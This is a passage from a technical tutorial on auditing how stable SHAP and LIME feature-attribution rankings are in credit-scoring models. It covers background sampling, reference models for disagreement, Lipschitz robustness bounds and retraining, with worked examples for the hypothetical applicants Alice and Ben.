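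Software defaults can hide the instability that comes from sampling the background. By default, SHAP's function for drawing a background takes 100 rows with seed 0, so a plain rerun uses the same rows. The function switched to sampling without replacement in version 0.42, so the same seed can give different rows in older and newer versions. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the software didn't log a message when it cut a background down to a sample until version 0.52. The R package kernelshap, from the developer group ModelOriented, can draw 200 rows itself if the user supplies no background. Storing the background rows is safer than recording only a seed.

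KernelSHAP's default feature selection also adds noise. Since version 0.47 of the SHAP library, KernelSHAP has kept only ten features per explanation unless the user sets the `l1_reg` option. As with LIME's feature selection, a new sample can change which ten it keeps. Hwang and colleagues used this setting on heart data with 278 features. Two runs shared only about a third of the features that either one kept, and the top three differed in about 80% of pairs of runs.

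They ran each explanation five times, which gives ten pairs to compare. That is enough to estimate an average over many applicants, but it gives only weak evidence about a single applicant. If a different top three turns up in 20% of runs, there is a 33% chance that it won't appear in any of five runs, and a 1% chance that it won't appear in any of 20.

*RoSHAP* (2026) resamples the data to estimate a full distribution for each feature's score, then gives higher ranks to features that are active, strong and stable. This ranking suits someone choosing features for a new model, but it is less suitable for Alice because favoring stability can move an influential feature down her list if its score varies a lot.

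### What to compare the disagreement with

An average top-three Jaccard distance of 0.74 is hard to interpret by itself. Two completely shuffled rankings would average 0.74 with eight features and 0.88 with 16. Complete shuffling is also too easy a standard to beat, so Hwang and colleagues compare the runs with random models that keep some of the original structure.

For rankings they use the Mallows model. It starts from one central order and makes a ranking less probable the more pairs of features it reverses:

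$$P(\pi) \propto q^{K(\pi)}$$

Here $K(\pi)$ is the number of reversed pairs. As $q$ goes from near 0 to near 1, the simulated rankings go from almost always matching the central order to being completely shuffled. For $q$ values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, they simulated 20,000 pairs of rankings each and averaged the distance between the two rankings in a pair. For German Credit, the lowest of the resulting reference values for the top-three Jaccard distance is 0.298.

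Some of this can be worked out by hand with formulas that *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) gives for a different purpose. At $q = 0.3$, the first feature in the central order ranks first 70% of the time, the second 21% and the third 6%. Two such rankings differ in their first feature 46% of the time and in their set of top three features 57% of the time.

For the scores themselves, the measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. The reference takes the total size of the scores, $T$, and divides it among the features at random using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for random shares that add up to one. On average the top $k$ features split a fraction $\rho$ of the total equally and the other features split the rest equally, while $\kappa$ controls how closely each draw follows these averages. If $a_i$ is feature $i$'s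 average share, two independent draws $X$ and $Y$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert^2 = 2T^2\cdot\frac{1-\sum_i a_i^2}{1+\kappa}.$$

With 16 features and the study's central values ($T = 0.4$, $k = 3$, $\rho = 0.7$, $\kappa = 10$), the typical distance is about 0.155. If two features with scores of 0.050 and 0.048 swap scores, the distance is only 0.003, but this may change which reasons an applicant receives.

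The Dirichlet reference is less strict than the Mallows one, so runs that look stable by Euclidean distance have passed an easier test. The Dirichlet model treats the top three features as interchangeable, so two of its draws have different leading features at least two-thirds of the time, compared with 46% for the Mallows model at $q = 0.3$. Hwang and colleagues chose $q$ and the Dirichlet settings to match the variation they saw in real SHAP scores, so the references describe typical variation and can't be used to decide how much is acceptable.

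### How often the rankings changed

The study covers five model classes on four tabular datasets: German Credit, Diabetes, ACS Income (US census data) and Give Me Some Credit, a large dataset of borrowers. The main experiment used 100 background rows and five runs per explanation. A pair of runs counted as an exceedance if the distance between them was above the low end of the reference range.

Almost no pairs exceeded the reference in Euclidean distance, but between 24% and 49% exceeded it in top-three Jaccard distance for the FT-Transformer, a neural network that adapts the transformer architecture to tabular data. Permutation sampling showed the same contrast as KernelSHAP.

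"Exceedance" sounds worse than it is. The smallest possible non-zero Jaccard distance for a top three is 0.5, which is above the threshold, so any change in the set counts. By that rule, 57% of pairs from the Mallows model at $q = 0.3$ would also exceed the reference. The raw rates for the FT-Transformer are easier to interpret next to the model's own:

| Share of pairs of runs that differ in | Leading feature | Top two | Top three |
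|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 14.3% | 25.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 52.6% | 49% |
| Mallows model, $q = 0.3$ | 46% | 55% | 57% |

(The German Credit figures for the top two and top three are averages over four ways of choosing the background. The other figures from the study are for random backgrounds.)

On German Credit, the top-ranked feature is fairly dependable and the third-ranked feature much less so. On Give Me Some Credit, even the top-ranked feature is nearly as unstable as in the random model, and it changed at least once across five runs for 67.7% of borrowers. A lender with that model shouldn't give borrowers a main reason based on one run.

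Retraining the model changed the explanations more on the two small datasets, and resampling the background rows changed them more on the two large ones. Perhaps this is because models retrained on a large dataset differ less from each other, while a sample of 100 background rows stays noisy however many rows it is drawn from. But four datasets are too few to establish that size is the cause, and some models didn't follow the pattern.

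Hwang and colleagues also found that confident predictions did not always have more stable explanations. With the model fixed, they compared predictions above 0.9 or below 0.1 with those between 0.4 and 0.6. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, several models' rankings changed at least as much for the confident group as for the uncertain one. Attribution scores can fluctuate less for confident predictions, but if the scores are also smaller and closer together, a slight change can still reorder them.

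For example, the model gave Alice a 94% probability of being a bad risk, yet no two of the five runs gave her the same top three features, and no feature made the top three in more than three runs. Her credit amount ranked anywhere from first to sixth. Alice is an extreme case, because only 0.2% of simulated sets of five rankings varied as much as hers. For the median applicant that figure was 68%, and three features made the top three in at least four runs.

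The explainer's seed did not control all the sampling inside the software, so the first part of the audit mixes noise from the background rows with noise from the choice of feature subsets. An analyst can use a third seed to separate them, first redrawing the subsets with the background rows fixed, then redrawing the background rows with the subsets fixed.

### Larger backgrounds

For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, raising the random background from 100 to 1,600 rows cut the share of pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows reduced it to about zero. The software could also evaluate all 256 subsets of the eight features in Diabetes, so no random sampling remained.

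On German Credit, by contrast, the top three still changed in about 9% to 13% of pairs for the two neural networks, even with all 790 training rows as background, except with clustering. The remaining noise probably came from the software sampling 1,024 of 65,536 subsets, since there was no background left to resample. When this pattern appears, it makes sense to sample more subsets.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, drew 100 background datasets of each size tested for a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,000 rows cut the variance of every feature's score to a fifth or less. They then ranked the features over all 13,476 test patients and split the ranking into quarters. Membership of the top quarter was fairly stable, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.90 at 100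 rows and 0.94 at 1,000. The second quarter was the least stable, at 0.79 and 0.86, and the order within the quarters still shifted at 1,000 rows. An applicant's third or fourth reason may therefore need more background rows than her first.

Choosing the background rows more carefully gave mixed results. Baniecki and colleagues found that compressed backgrounds made score estimates about 50% more stable. In Hwang and colleagues' runs on Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature changed in 42.9% of pairs without compression and 32.0% with it, but on German Credit and Diabetes compression raised the rate slightly. Reducing noise in the scores helps the ranking only where the remaining noise is smaller than the gaps between features' scores.

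Explanations that use conditional removal also need to be rerun. On the Diabetes dataset, averaged over two neural networks, pairs of runs had the same top three features 84% of the time with conditional estimates and 77% of the time with marginal ones.

### Why clustered backgrounds look better than they are

For larger problems, SHAP's developers suggest summarising the background with K-means, which groups similar rows and replaces each group with its centre. Judged by reruns, this looks like an excellent choice, because Hwang and colleagues found that K-means explanations varied much less between runs than those from any other background.

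They then compared each explanation with a reference that used every training row and the same number of feature subsets. On both datasets compared, Diabetes and Give Me Some Credit, K-means explanations were often further from the reference than the others. The reference is also an estimate, so these distances aren't exact errors, but Baniecki and colleagues also found larger errors with clustering.

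Rerunning the explanation doesn't reveal the error from summarising the background data with k-means, because k-means finds nearly the same centres every time. Suppose $f = x_1^2 + x_2$ is explained at $(1.2, 1)$, where $x_1$ is $-1$ or $1$ equally often in the data and $x_2$ averages 0. With all the rows as background, $x_1$ scores $1.44 - 1 = 0.44$ and $x_2$ scores 1. A single cluster has its centre at $(0,0)$, where $x_1^2$ is 0, so $x_1$ scores 1.44 and ranks first. Every rerun gives this same wrong order. More clusters reduce the error, but the centres are still less spread out than the rows they replace.

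An audit that measures only repeatability would therefore select K-means for the wrong reason. For at least a sample of cases, the analyst needs to compare the explanations with those from a run on the full training data, or on as many real rows as is practical.

### A worked audit

Suppose a lender refuses Ben a loan. Its model has six features, so KernelSHAP can evaluate all 64 subsets, and the only noise comes from sampling the background rows. The lender explains the refusal five times, using the same model but a new random background of 100 rows each time. The invented scores below are contributions to Ben's predicted probability of default.

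| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.120 | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.1158 | 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.085 | 0.090 | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.088 | 0.0894 | 5 |
| Checking account | 0.054 | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.066 | 0.057 | 0.0592 | 2 |
| Credit amount | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.063 | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.0578 | 3 |
| Employment | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.0200 | 0 |
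| Age | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0104 | 0 |

The largest Euclidean distance between two runs is 0.037, far below the Dirichlet reference of about 0.13 for scores of this size. Spearman correlation averages 0.94, and rank-biased overlap averages 0.91. Judged by these measures alone, the explanation seems stable.

But the top three differ in six of the ten pairs, because third place is sometimes credit amount and sometimes checking account. The average Jaccard distance is 0.30. The Mallows model at $q = 0.3$ would give different sets in 56% of pairs, so Ben's third reason is about as unsettled as in that random model. The leading feature differs in four pairs, all because of run 4.

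The means help separate these two problems. A marginal score is an average over background rows, so the mean of the five runs equals the score from one run with all 500 rows. On average, savings leads loan duration by 0.0264, with a standard error of 0.0081 across the runs. That lead is 3.3 standard errors, above the 2.78 required for significance at the 5% level with five runs, so savings' first place is reasonably secure despite run 4.

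Checking account leads credit amount by only 0.0014, with a standard error of 0.0038, even though credit amount made the top three more often. If the true gap were 0.0014, it would take around 141 runs, or 14,000 background rows, for the gap to reach about twice its standard error. The extra runs wouldn't help Ben, because the difference is only about 0.14 percentage points of predicted risk.

The lender should give Ben savings as the main reason and loan duration as the second. It can stop there or list checking account and credit amount as joint third, but it shouldn't rank one above the other. If it plans to retrain the model before Ben reapplies, it also needs the second part of the audit, because all five runs used the same model.

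## Testing whether small input changes alter the explanation

All five of Ben's explanations were for the same application. If a clerk had entered his savings slightly wrong, or if he reapplied a month later with a little more money, his application would hardly change, so he would expect the same reasons. Lin and colleagues prove a limit on how far the scores can move when the input changes slightly, and a companion theorem for changes to the model.

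### From the model to the scores

The proof starts from the model's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in input that caused it:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

The distance on the right combines all the features, so it makes sense to put them on a common scale first. Otherwise a change of one dollar in income would count as much as a change of one year in age.

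Under baseline or marginal removal, coalition values are no steeper than the model, because the replacement values for the missing features don't depend on the input. The coalition values for $x$ and $x'$ therefore average the model's output over the same replacements. For each replacement, the two outputs differ by at most $L\lVert x - x'\rVert$, so their averages also differ by at most that amount.

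Conditional removal is harder to control, because changing the known features also changes the replacements. If Ben asks for a slightly larger loan, the method draws durations from a slightly different group of applicants. Lin and colleagues measure this shift by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They assume that it is at most $M$ times the change in the known features. If the model's output always lies between $-B$ and $B$, the shift adds up to $2BM$ to the constant, making it $L + 2BM$. For standardised Gaussian features with correlation matrix $\Sigma$,

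$$M = \tfrac12\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma^{-1}) - \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma^{-1})},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. $M$ is zero when the features are independent and grows without limit as two of them become collinear.

The last step goes from coalition values to scores. Leave-one-out, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value are all weighted sums of coalition values, so one can write $\phi = Av$, where $v$ lists the $2^d$ coalition values and the matrix $A$ holds the weights. For each feature, the positive weights add up to 1 and the negative ones to −1. If no coalition value moves by more than $c$, no score can move by more than $2c$, and the Euclidean distance between the old and new lists of $d$ scores is at most $2c\sqrt d$. Multiplying the factors gives the theorem:

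$$\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert \;\le\; 2\sqrt d\,(L+2BM)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

with the term $2BM$ left out under baseline or marginal removal.

This result does not cover LIME's default treatment of tabular data, because the scores jump when a value crosses from one bin to another. In the earlier example of a linear model with a coefficient of 1, moving a feature from −0.1 to 0.1 changed LIME's score from −3.33 to 3.33. With one feature and $L = 1$, the theorem would limit the change to 0.4.

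### In what sense Banzhaf and Shapley values are the most robust

The factor $2\sqrt d$ is the same for all three summary techniques, so it is no reason to prefer one of them. Lin and colleagues also compare the techniques by the spectral norm $\lVert A\rVert_2$, the largest possible ratio of the Euclidean change in the scores to the Euclidean change in the whole list of coalition values.

| Summary technique | Spectral norm | With 4 features | With 16 features |
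|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value | $2^{1-d/2}$ | 0.50 | 0.008 |
| Shapley value | $\sqrt{2/d}$ | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Adding features in one fixed order | $\sqrt{2+2\cos(\pi/(d+1))}$ | 1.90 | 1.99 |
| Leave-one-out | $\sqrt{d+1}$ | 2.24 | 4.12 |

The Banzhaf value has the lowest norm of all linear techniques that treat features symmetrically and keep each score between the feature's smallest and largest contribution. Leave-one-out has the highest, because it depends on only a few coalition values and any change in those values carries over fully to the scores.

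The Shapley value has the lowest norm among techniques that keep scores within the same range and also make them add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$. The requirement on the sum limits how low the norm can be. If $v(D)$ rises by $a$ and $v(\emptyset)$ falls by $a$, a disturbance of size $a\sqrt2$, the scores have to rise by $2a$ in total. The Euclidean change in the scores is smallest when this increase is spread evenly over the $d$ features, and it is then $2a/\sqrt d$. The ratio of the two sizes is $\sqrt{2/d}$, so no technique that meets the requirement can have a norm below $\sqrt{2/d}$. The fixed-order rule, which van Batenburg used as a counterexample, has the highest norm in this class.

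Using the spectral norm also tightens the theorem's bound for the Banzhaf value. If each of the $2^d$ coalition values changes by at most $c$, the vector of all these values changes by at most $2^{d/2}c$ in Euclidean norm, so the scores change by at most $2^{1-d/2}\cdot 2^{d/2}c = 2c$. With 16 features, the factor in the bound falls from 8 to 2. The same calculation doesn't improve the bound for the Shapley value with that many features.

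### What the limit allows in a small example

Lin and colleagues test the theorem with four features and a logistic regression with coefficients $(5, 0, 3, 1)$. The first two features have correlation $\rho$ and the others are independent. The logistic curve has a slope of at most 1/4, so

$$L = \tfrac14\sqrt{5^2+0^2+3^2+1^2} \approx 1.48.$$

Suppose the input changes by 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation. With four features, $2\sqrt d$ is 4, so under marginal removal the scores can change by at most $4 \times 1.48 \times 0.1 \approx 0.59$. For conditional removal at $\rho = 0.5$, the formula gives $M \approx 0.577$, so with $B = 1$ the limit is $4 \times (1.48 + 1.15) \times 0.1 \approx 1.05$.

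These are huge allowances for scores that divide up a probability. There are several reasons why the limits are so loose:

- The constant $L$ describes the model where it is steepest, at a predicted probability of 0.5. At a probability of 0.95, the logistic curve is only about a fifth as steep.
- The factor $2\sqrt d$ assumes that every score moves as far as it can at the same time. For this model under marginal removal, a score responds to its own feature with a slope of at most a quarter of that feature's coefficient. It responds to any other feature with at most an eighth of that other feature's coefficient, because the other feature comes first in only half of the orders. Combining these slopes lowers the limit from 0.59 to about 0.20.
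- The theorem doesn't use the fact that Shapley scores for a probability always lie between −1 and 1. Once $L\lVert x-x'\rVert$ exceeds 1, which happens here at a change of 0.68, the limit is larger than any change that could occur.
- Setting $B = 1$ allows for outputs from −1 to 1, but probabilities only go from 0 to 1. Subtracting 0.5 from the model's output doesn't affect Shapley values and makes $B = 0.5$, which lowers the conditional limit from 1.05 to 0.82.

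The conditional limit is even looser for Gaussian features. Changing a known feature shifts the distribution of the missing ones but keeps its shape. In this example, the coalition values are therefore never steeper than the model, so the limit of 0.59 holds for conditional removal at any correlation, whereas the general formula gives 1.82 at $\rho = 0.9$ and infinity at $\rho = 1$.

### When two features keep their order

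Lin and colleagues limit the change in the scores and don't state a result about rankings, but one follows from their theorem. Let $\varepsilon$ be the theorem's limit. If scores $i$ and $j$ change by $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$, the gap between them changes by at most

$$|\Delta_i| + |\Delta_j| \le \sqrt{2(\Delta_i^2+\Delta_j^2)} \le \sqrt2\,\varepsilon.$$

So the two features keep their order if the gap between them is larger than $\sqrt 2$ times the limit. In the example, the gap has to exceed 0.84 under marginal removal and 1.49 under conditional removal. Two Shapley scores for a probability can't differ by more than 1, so the gap can never be large enough under conditional removal.

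A sharper rule comes from looking at the gap directly. The difference between two Shapley values is a weighted average of $v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\})$ over all sets $S$ that contain neither feature, with weights that add up to 1. Under marginal removal, each coalition value moves by at most $L\lVert x-x'\rVert$, so the order holds if

$$\phi_i - \phi_j > 2L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The required gap falls from 0.84 to 0.30, and it no longer depends on the number of features. The same rule holds for the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out, so the Banzhaf value's advantage in the spectral norm doesn't give it a better guarantee for rankings. (The sharper rule is for signed scores. When an analyst ranks features by absolute size and the two scores have opposite signs, only the $\sqrt2$ rule applies.)

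Even the sharper rule is too strict to be much use on its own. In Ben's explanation, savings ranked ahead of loan duration by 0.0264. If his model were as steep as the one in the example, the rule would guarantee that order only for changes smaller than 0.009 standard deviations. The order might still survive a larger change, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Making the model less steep

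To compare the theoretical limits with observed changes, Lin and colleagues trained the logistic regression on 500 points and explained 50 others. They shifted each of the 50 points in 50 random directions at each of 50 distances, up to a distance of 2, and recorded the largest change in the scores at each distance. All the changes were below the limits, as the theorem guarantees. The largest changes also grew in proportion to the model's coefficients when these were scaled from 0.05 to 2 times their original size. Under conditional removal, the changes grew with the correlation too, but they were still finite at a correlation of 1, where the theorem's limit is infinite.

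If steepness drives the instability, training a flatter model should reduce it. Lin and colleagues tried weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. The product of the sizes of a network's layers is an upper limit on its Lipschitz constant, so smaller weights push that limit down. They tested four datasets:

| Dataset | Model | Features being scored | Test accuracy with more weight decay |
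|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | Fully connected network | 11 measurements | Little difference |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Small convolutional network | Patches of 4 × 4 pixels | Little difference |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-18 | Patches of 4 × 4 pixels | Little difference |
| Imagenette (larger photographs) | ResNet-50 | Patches of 16 × 16 pixels | Worse at the higher settings |

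The wine experiment is the cleanest because its 11 features have only 2,048 subsets, so Lin and colleagues could evaluate them all. They explained 500 wines and shifted each in ten random directions at each of four distances. The Shapley values changed less for models trained with more weight decay, at every distance and under baseline, marginal and conditional removal. They found the same pattern on the three image datasets, where they tested only baseline removal.

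Scores can change less without the ranking becoming more stable. A flatter model also tends to have smaller scores with smaller gaps between them, and if the scores and their changes were both halved, the ranking would be just as fragile. But on the wine and MNIST datasets, Lin and colleagues found that weight decay improved the Spearman correlation between the original and shifted explanations, so the ranking also became more stable in those cases.

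Weight decay is therefore worth trying for anyone training a neural network, as long as they check accuracy at each setting. It changes the model, so an auditor can't use it on a model that is already finished. It also doesn't apply to decision trees, which don't have a finite Lipschitz constant. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tree's output is constant within each leaf, so it jumps when a value crosses a split.

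### Searching for the worst nearby input

A global constant covers every possible input, but Ben only needs to know about applications close to his own. Before Lin and colleagues proved their theorem, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed measuring steepness around one input at a time. They treat the explanation itself as the function and look for the nearby input with the largest ratio:

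$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon}\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

They used a radius of $\epsilon = 0.1$ and searched with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next input to try. Because LIME and SHAP are slow, each search for them had only 40 tries, compared with 200 for faster methods. Categorical data can't be shifted by a tiny amount, so they compared each person with other real people in the test set.

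Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier on a simple two-dimensional dataset. For a neural network on the same data, the explanations varied considerably between some neighbouring points. On MNIST, random noise that barely changed the predicted probability sometimes changed the explanation greatly, especially for LIME. They conclude that LIME, SHAP and similar methods are less stable than methods based on the model's gradients.

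The search gives a lower limit on the worst case, since 40 tries can easily miss the worst nearby input. Lin and colleagues' theorem gives an upper limit, so the true worst case lies between the two. Sampling noise can also inflate the ratio. If two runs on the same input differ by 0.02 and the search tries an input 0.01 away, the ratio is about 2 even if the change in input had no effect. Lin and colleagues found that the amount sampling adds to the change in scores doesn't depend on how far the input moved. An analyst should therefore use the same background rows and feature subsets for both inputs.

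The other problem is that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used random forests for most of their tabular tests. Near a split, a forest's scores can jump by 0.05 between inputs that are 0.001 apart, a ratio of 50. If the inputs are 0.0001 apart, the ratio is 500, so the ratio mostly reflects how close the search came to a split.

Tree models allow a better test because, with fixed background rows, marginal Shapley values can't change until one of the input's values crosses a split in the model. An analyst can look up the nearest splits above and below each of Ben's values, and the explanation stays constant while every value remains between its splits. If his savings are 1,980 and the nearest splits are at 1,500 and 2,000, the analyst only needs to rerun the explanation with savings just above 2,000. A large ensemble may have so many splits that these ranges are tiny, and the sampling test described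 below is then more practical.

For tree models, Zhu and colleagues' own method keeps the splits fixed and calculates how far each Shapley value could move if a few more training cases of unknown class landed in the leaves. A leaf in which 20 of 60 cases defaulted would have a default rate between 20/61 and 21/61 after one more case. The resulting intervals can reveal that a score depends on a leaf with very little data, but they don't cover changes to Ben's application.

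Local tests also give conflicting results on whether LIME or SHAP is more stable. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) found SHAP more stable by the local Lipschitz measure, for logistic regression and naive Bayes models. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found LIME more stable. In one group of fairly accurate models, LIME's average sensitivity was 0.181 and KernelSHAP's was 1.362. LIME's bins may explain part of this difference, because its result depends on how often the changed inputs cross a bin boundary. The two methods' scores also measure different things, so comparing how often each method's top three features change makes more sense.

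LIME can also be made smooth by design. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that C-LIME, a version for continuous features, has a finite Lipschitz constant. This constant depends on the model's largest gradient and on how widely the sampled points are spread, but not on the number of features. Spreading the points more widely makes the explanation more stable but less local, the same trade-off as with LIME's kernel width.

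### Testing typical changes instead of the worst one

Several papers try to avoid the looseness of a global constant. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with the probability that the model changes slowly between two nearby inputs. The paper uses this to derive a minimum probability that two similar inputs get similar explanations, for SHAP and some other methods. This approach suits a model that is smooth almost everywhere but has a few steep places, which would make a global constant too large to be useful.

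Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, also regard global constants as too conservative and estimate stability by sampling. They define stability differently, as how often the prediction stays the same when a few more features are added to the ones an explanation selected. But their sampling argument works for any yes-or-no question, including whether Ben's top three features stay the same when his application changes slightly.

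To estimate that share to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, one needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

random nearby inputs. For a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 738, however many features there are. A pass requires far fewer. If the top three stay the same in all of $N \ge \ln\delta/\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ samples, one can be 95% confident that at most 5% of such changes would alter them. Here $N$ is only 59, which is practical even for a slow explainer.

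The result applies only to the kind of changes the analyst samples, so these should resemble real errors. For Ben, that might mean rounding his income to the nearest hundred or changing his savings by no more than they normally vary in a month. Adding the same amount of noise to every feature could create unrealistic inputs, such as a loan that lasts 23.4 months or an applicant with half a dependant, and explanations for these aren't useful.

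Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, also focus on ordinary noise. They calculate the average distance $\Delta$ between the original explanation and the explanations of slightly changed inputs, then report $1/(1+\Delta)$, so that 1 means perfectly stable. This index depends on the units of the scores. An average distance of 0.05 in probability gives 0.95, but the same distance expressed as 5 percentage points gives 0.17. The index can therefore compare explanations only when their scores are on the same scale, and it doesn't show whether the top features changed.

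*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits on the exact Shapley values for neural networks. The algorithm splits the feature subsets into groups and works out, layer by layer, the range of contributions a feature can make within each group. Splitting the groups further can make the limits as narrow as needed, though the time required can grow exponentially with the number of features. If the lower limit for savings is above the upper limit for loan duration, savings is proved to have the larger Shapley value, so sampling noise can't explain their order. But these limits hold only for one exact input. To cover a small change in Ben's savings, the method would have to handle a range of inputs.

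### When the explanation ought to change

A change in the explanation is sometimes correct, though all these tests count it as a fault. Suppose a lender's model treats loans above 10,000 differently because they need collateral. Applicants at 9,900 and 10,100 then face different rules and should get different reasons. Giving both the same explanation would hide this difference, which they need to know about.

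SHAP scores must change whenever a small input change alters the prediction. With a fixed background, $v(\emptyset)$ doesn't depend on the input, so the total of the scores changes by exactly as much as the prediction. If a small change in the loan raises the predicted risk by 0.10, the scores must rise by 0.10 in total. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, make the general point that SHAP values are stable only where the model is. They suggest telling the user how far each feature can move before the scores change noticeably. A doctor who knows that a score holds across a region can learn something from it about how the model treats similar patients, not just the one being explained.

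Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that whether an explanation should be more stable than the model depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise that mattered for one picture but not the next. Someone using the model to learn about the world needs the influences that persist across similar inputs, and may reasonably want the extra stability.

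*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that stability can conflict with usefulness. It calls an attribution recourse sensitive if, whenever some change within reach would get the person a good enough result, moving the input in the direction of the scores does so too. For some continuous models, no attribution can both be recourse sensitive and change continuously with the input.

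A simple case is $f(x) = x^2$, for a person who can move $x$ by at most 1 and needs to raise the output by 0.5. The score must be positive at $x = 0.5$, where only moving right works, and negative at $x = -0.5$, where only moving left works. A continuous score must therefore be zero somewhere between them. But a score of zero means that neither direction works, and near $x = 0$ both do.

The theorem does limited damage to SHAP, because SHAP scores don't tell people which way to change a feature. If Ben's income is below average and higher incomes improve the chance of approval, SHAP gives his income a negative score, yet he should raise it. SHAP is therefore not recourse sensitive even for linear models, where Fokkema and colleagues show that a suitable attribution exists. Their result matters more for a lender that wants to give applicants advice. They argue that such a lender should put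 recourse before stability, and they suggest giving people several options instead of one. Near $x = 0$, the lender would say that either direction works. The list of options can then change gradually between similar applicants, even where the best single option changes abruptly.

An analyst who sees Ben's reasons change should therefore first repeat the comparison with the same background rows and feature subsets. If the reasons still change and the original gap between the two features was tiny, they should share a place in the ranking. If the gap was large, the model behaves differently nearby, and someone who knows the lending rules should judge whether the difference is justified. A step at 10,000 is fine if it matches the collateral policy, and the lender should tell applicants about it. But a step at 9,940 that matches no lending rule is probably an accident of the training data, and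 smoothing the explanation would make it harder to find.

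## Testing whether retraining changes the ranking

The model may have changed by the time Ben reapplies, even if his application hasn't. Lenders refit their models as new loans come in, and a new version can give him a different main reason even if it is exactly as accurate as the old one. This happens because two models can make the same predictions for every real applicant while relying on different features.

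### When two models get similar explanations

The companion theorem of Lin and colleagues limits how far the scores can move when the model changes from $f$ to $f'$ and the input stays the same. For leave-one-out, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value,

$$\lVert\phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\rVert \;\le\; 2\sqrt d\;\lVert f-f'\rVert_\infty,$$

where $\lVert f-f'\rVert_\infty$ is the largest difference between the two models' outputs. Under baseline or marginal removal, this means the largest difference on any input at all, including impossible ones. Under conditional removal, only inputs that can occur in real data count.

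The proof is much like the one for input changes. Both models receive the same filled-in inputs, so their coalition values can't differ by more than their outputs do on those inputs. Going from coalition values to scores then multiplies this bound by $2\sqrt d$, as before.

A lemma behind the theorem describes more precisely which inputs matter. Take any region of inputs, let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the models inside it, and let $Q$ be the probability that a filled-in input lands inside it. If outputs lie between $-B$ and $B$, then

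$$|v_f(S)-v_{f'}(S)| \;\le\; \delta\,Q + 2B\,(1-Q).$$

Suppose two credit models' predicted probabilities never differ by more than 0.01 on realistic applicants, but 10% of the filled-in applicants are unrealistic. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so we can set $2B = 1$. The coalition values can then differ by as much as $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.109$, about eleven times the maximum difference on realistic applicants.

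A duplicated feature shows how this affects a ranking. Let $f = 5x_1$ and $f' = 5x_2$, and suppose that $x_1 = x_2$ in every row of the data, with an average of zero. The two models make identical predictions for everyone. Baseline removal at $(1,1)$, with a baseline of zeros, gives these coalition values:

| Known features | Filled-in input | Output of $f$ | Output of $f'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 |
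| $x_1$ | $(1,0)$ | 5 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | $(0,1)$ | 0 | 5 |
| Both | $(1,1)$ | 5 | 5 |

The Shapley values are $(5,0)$ for $f$ and $(0,5)$ for $f'$. They differ only because of the two middle rows, which contain inputs that never occur. With conditional removal, knowing either feature reveals the other, so the output is 5 as soon as one is known, and both models get scores of $(2.5, 2.5)$.

Lin and colleagues ran a similar test with four features and two logistic regressions, with coefficients $(5,0,3,1)$ and $(0,5,3,1)$. When the first two features were identical, the two models had almost the same conditional scores, but their baseline and marginal scores could differ greatly. The advantage of conditional removal shrank as the correlation between those two features fell, because the models' predictions then began to differ on real data too.

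By the same argument as for input changes, if the two models differ by at most $\delta$ on the filled-in inputs, the gap between two Shapley values changes by at most $2\delta$. Savings led loan duration by 0.0264 in Ben's explanation, so a new model will keep that order if its predictions stay within 0.0132 of the old ones on those inputs. An analyst can check this by running both models on those inputs, but the same runs are enough to compute both explanations.

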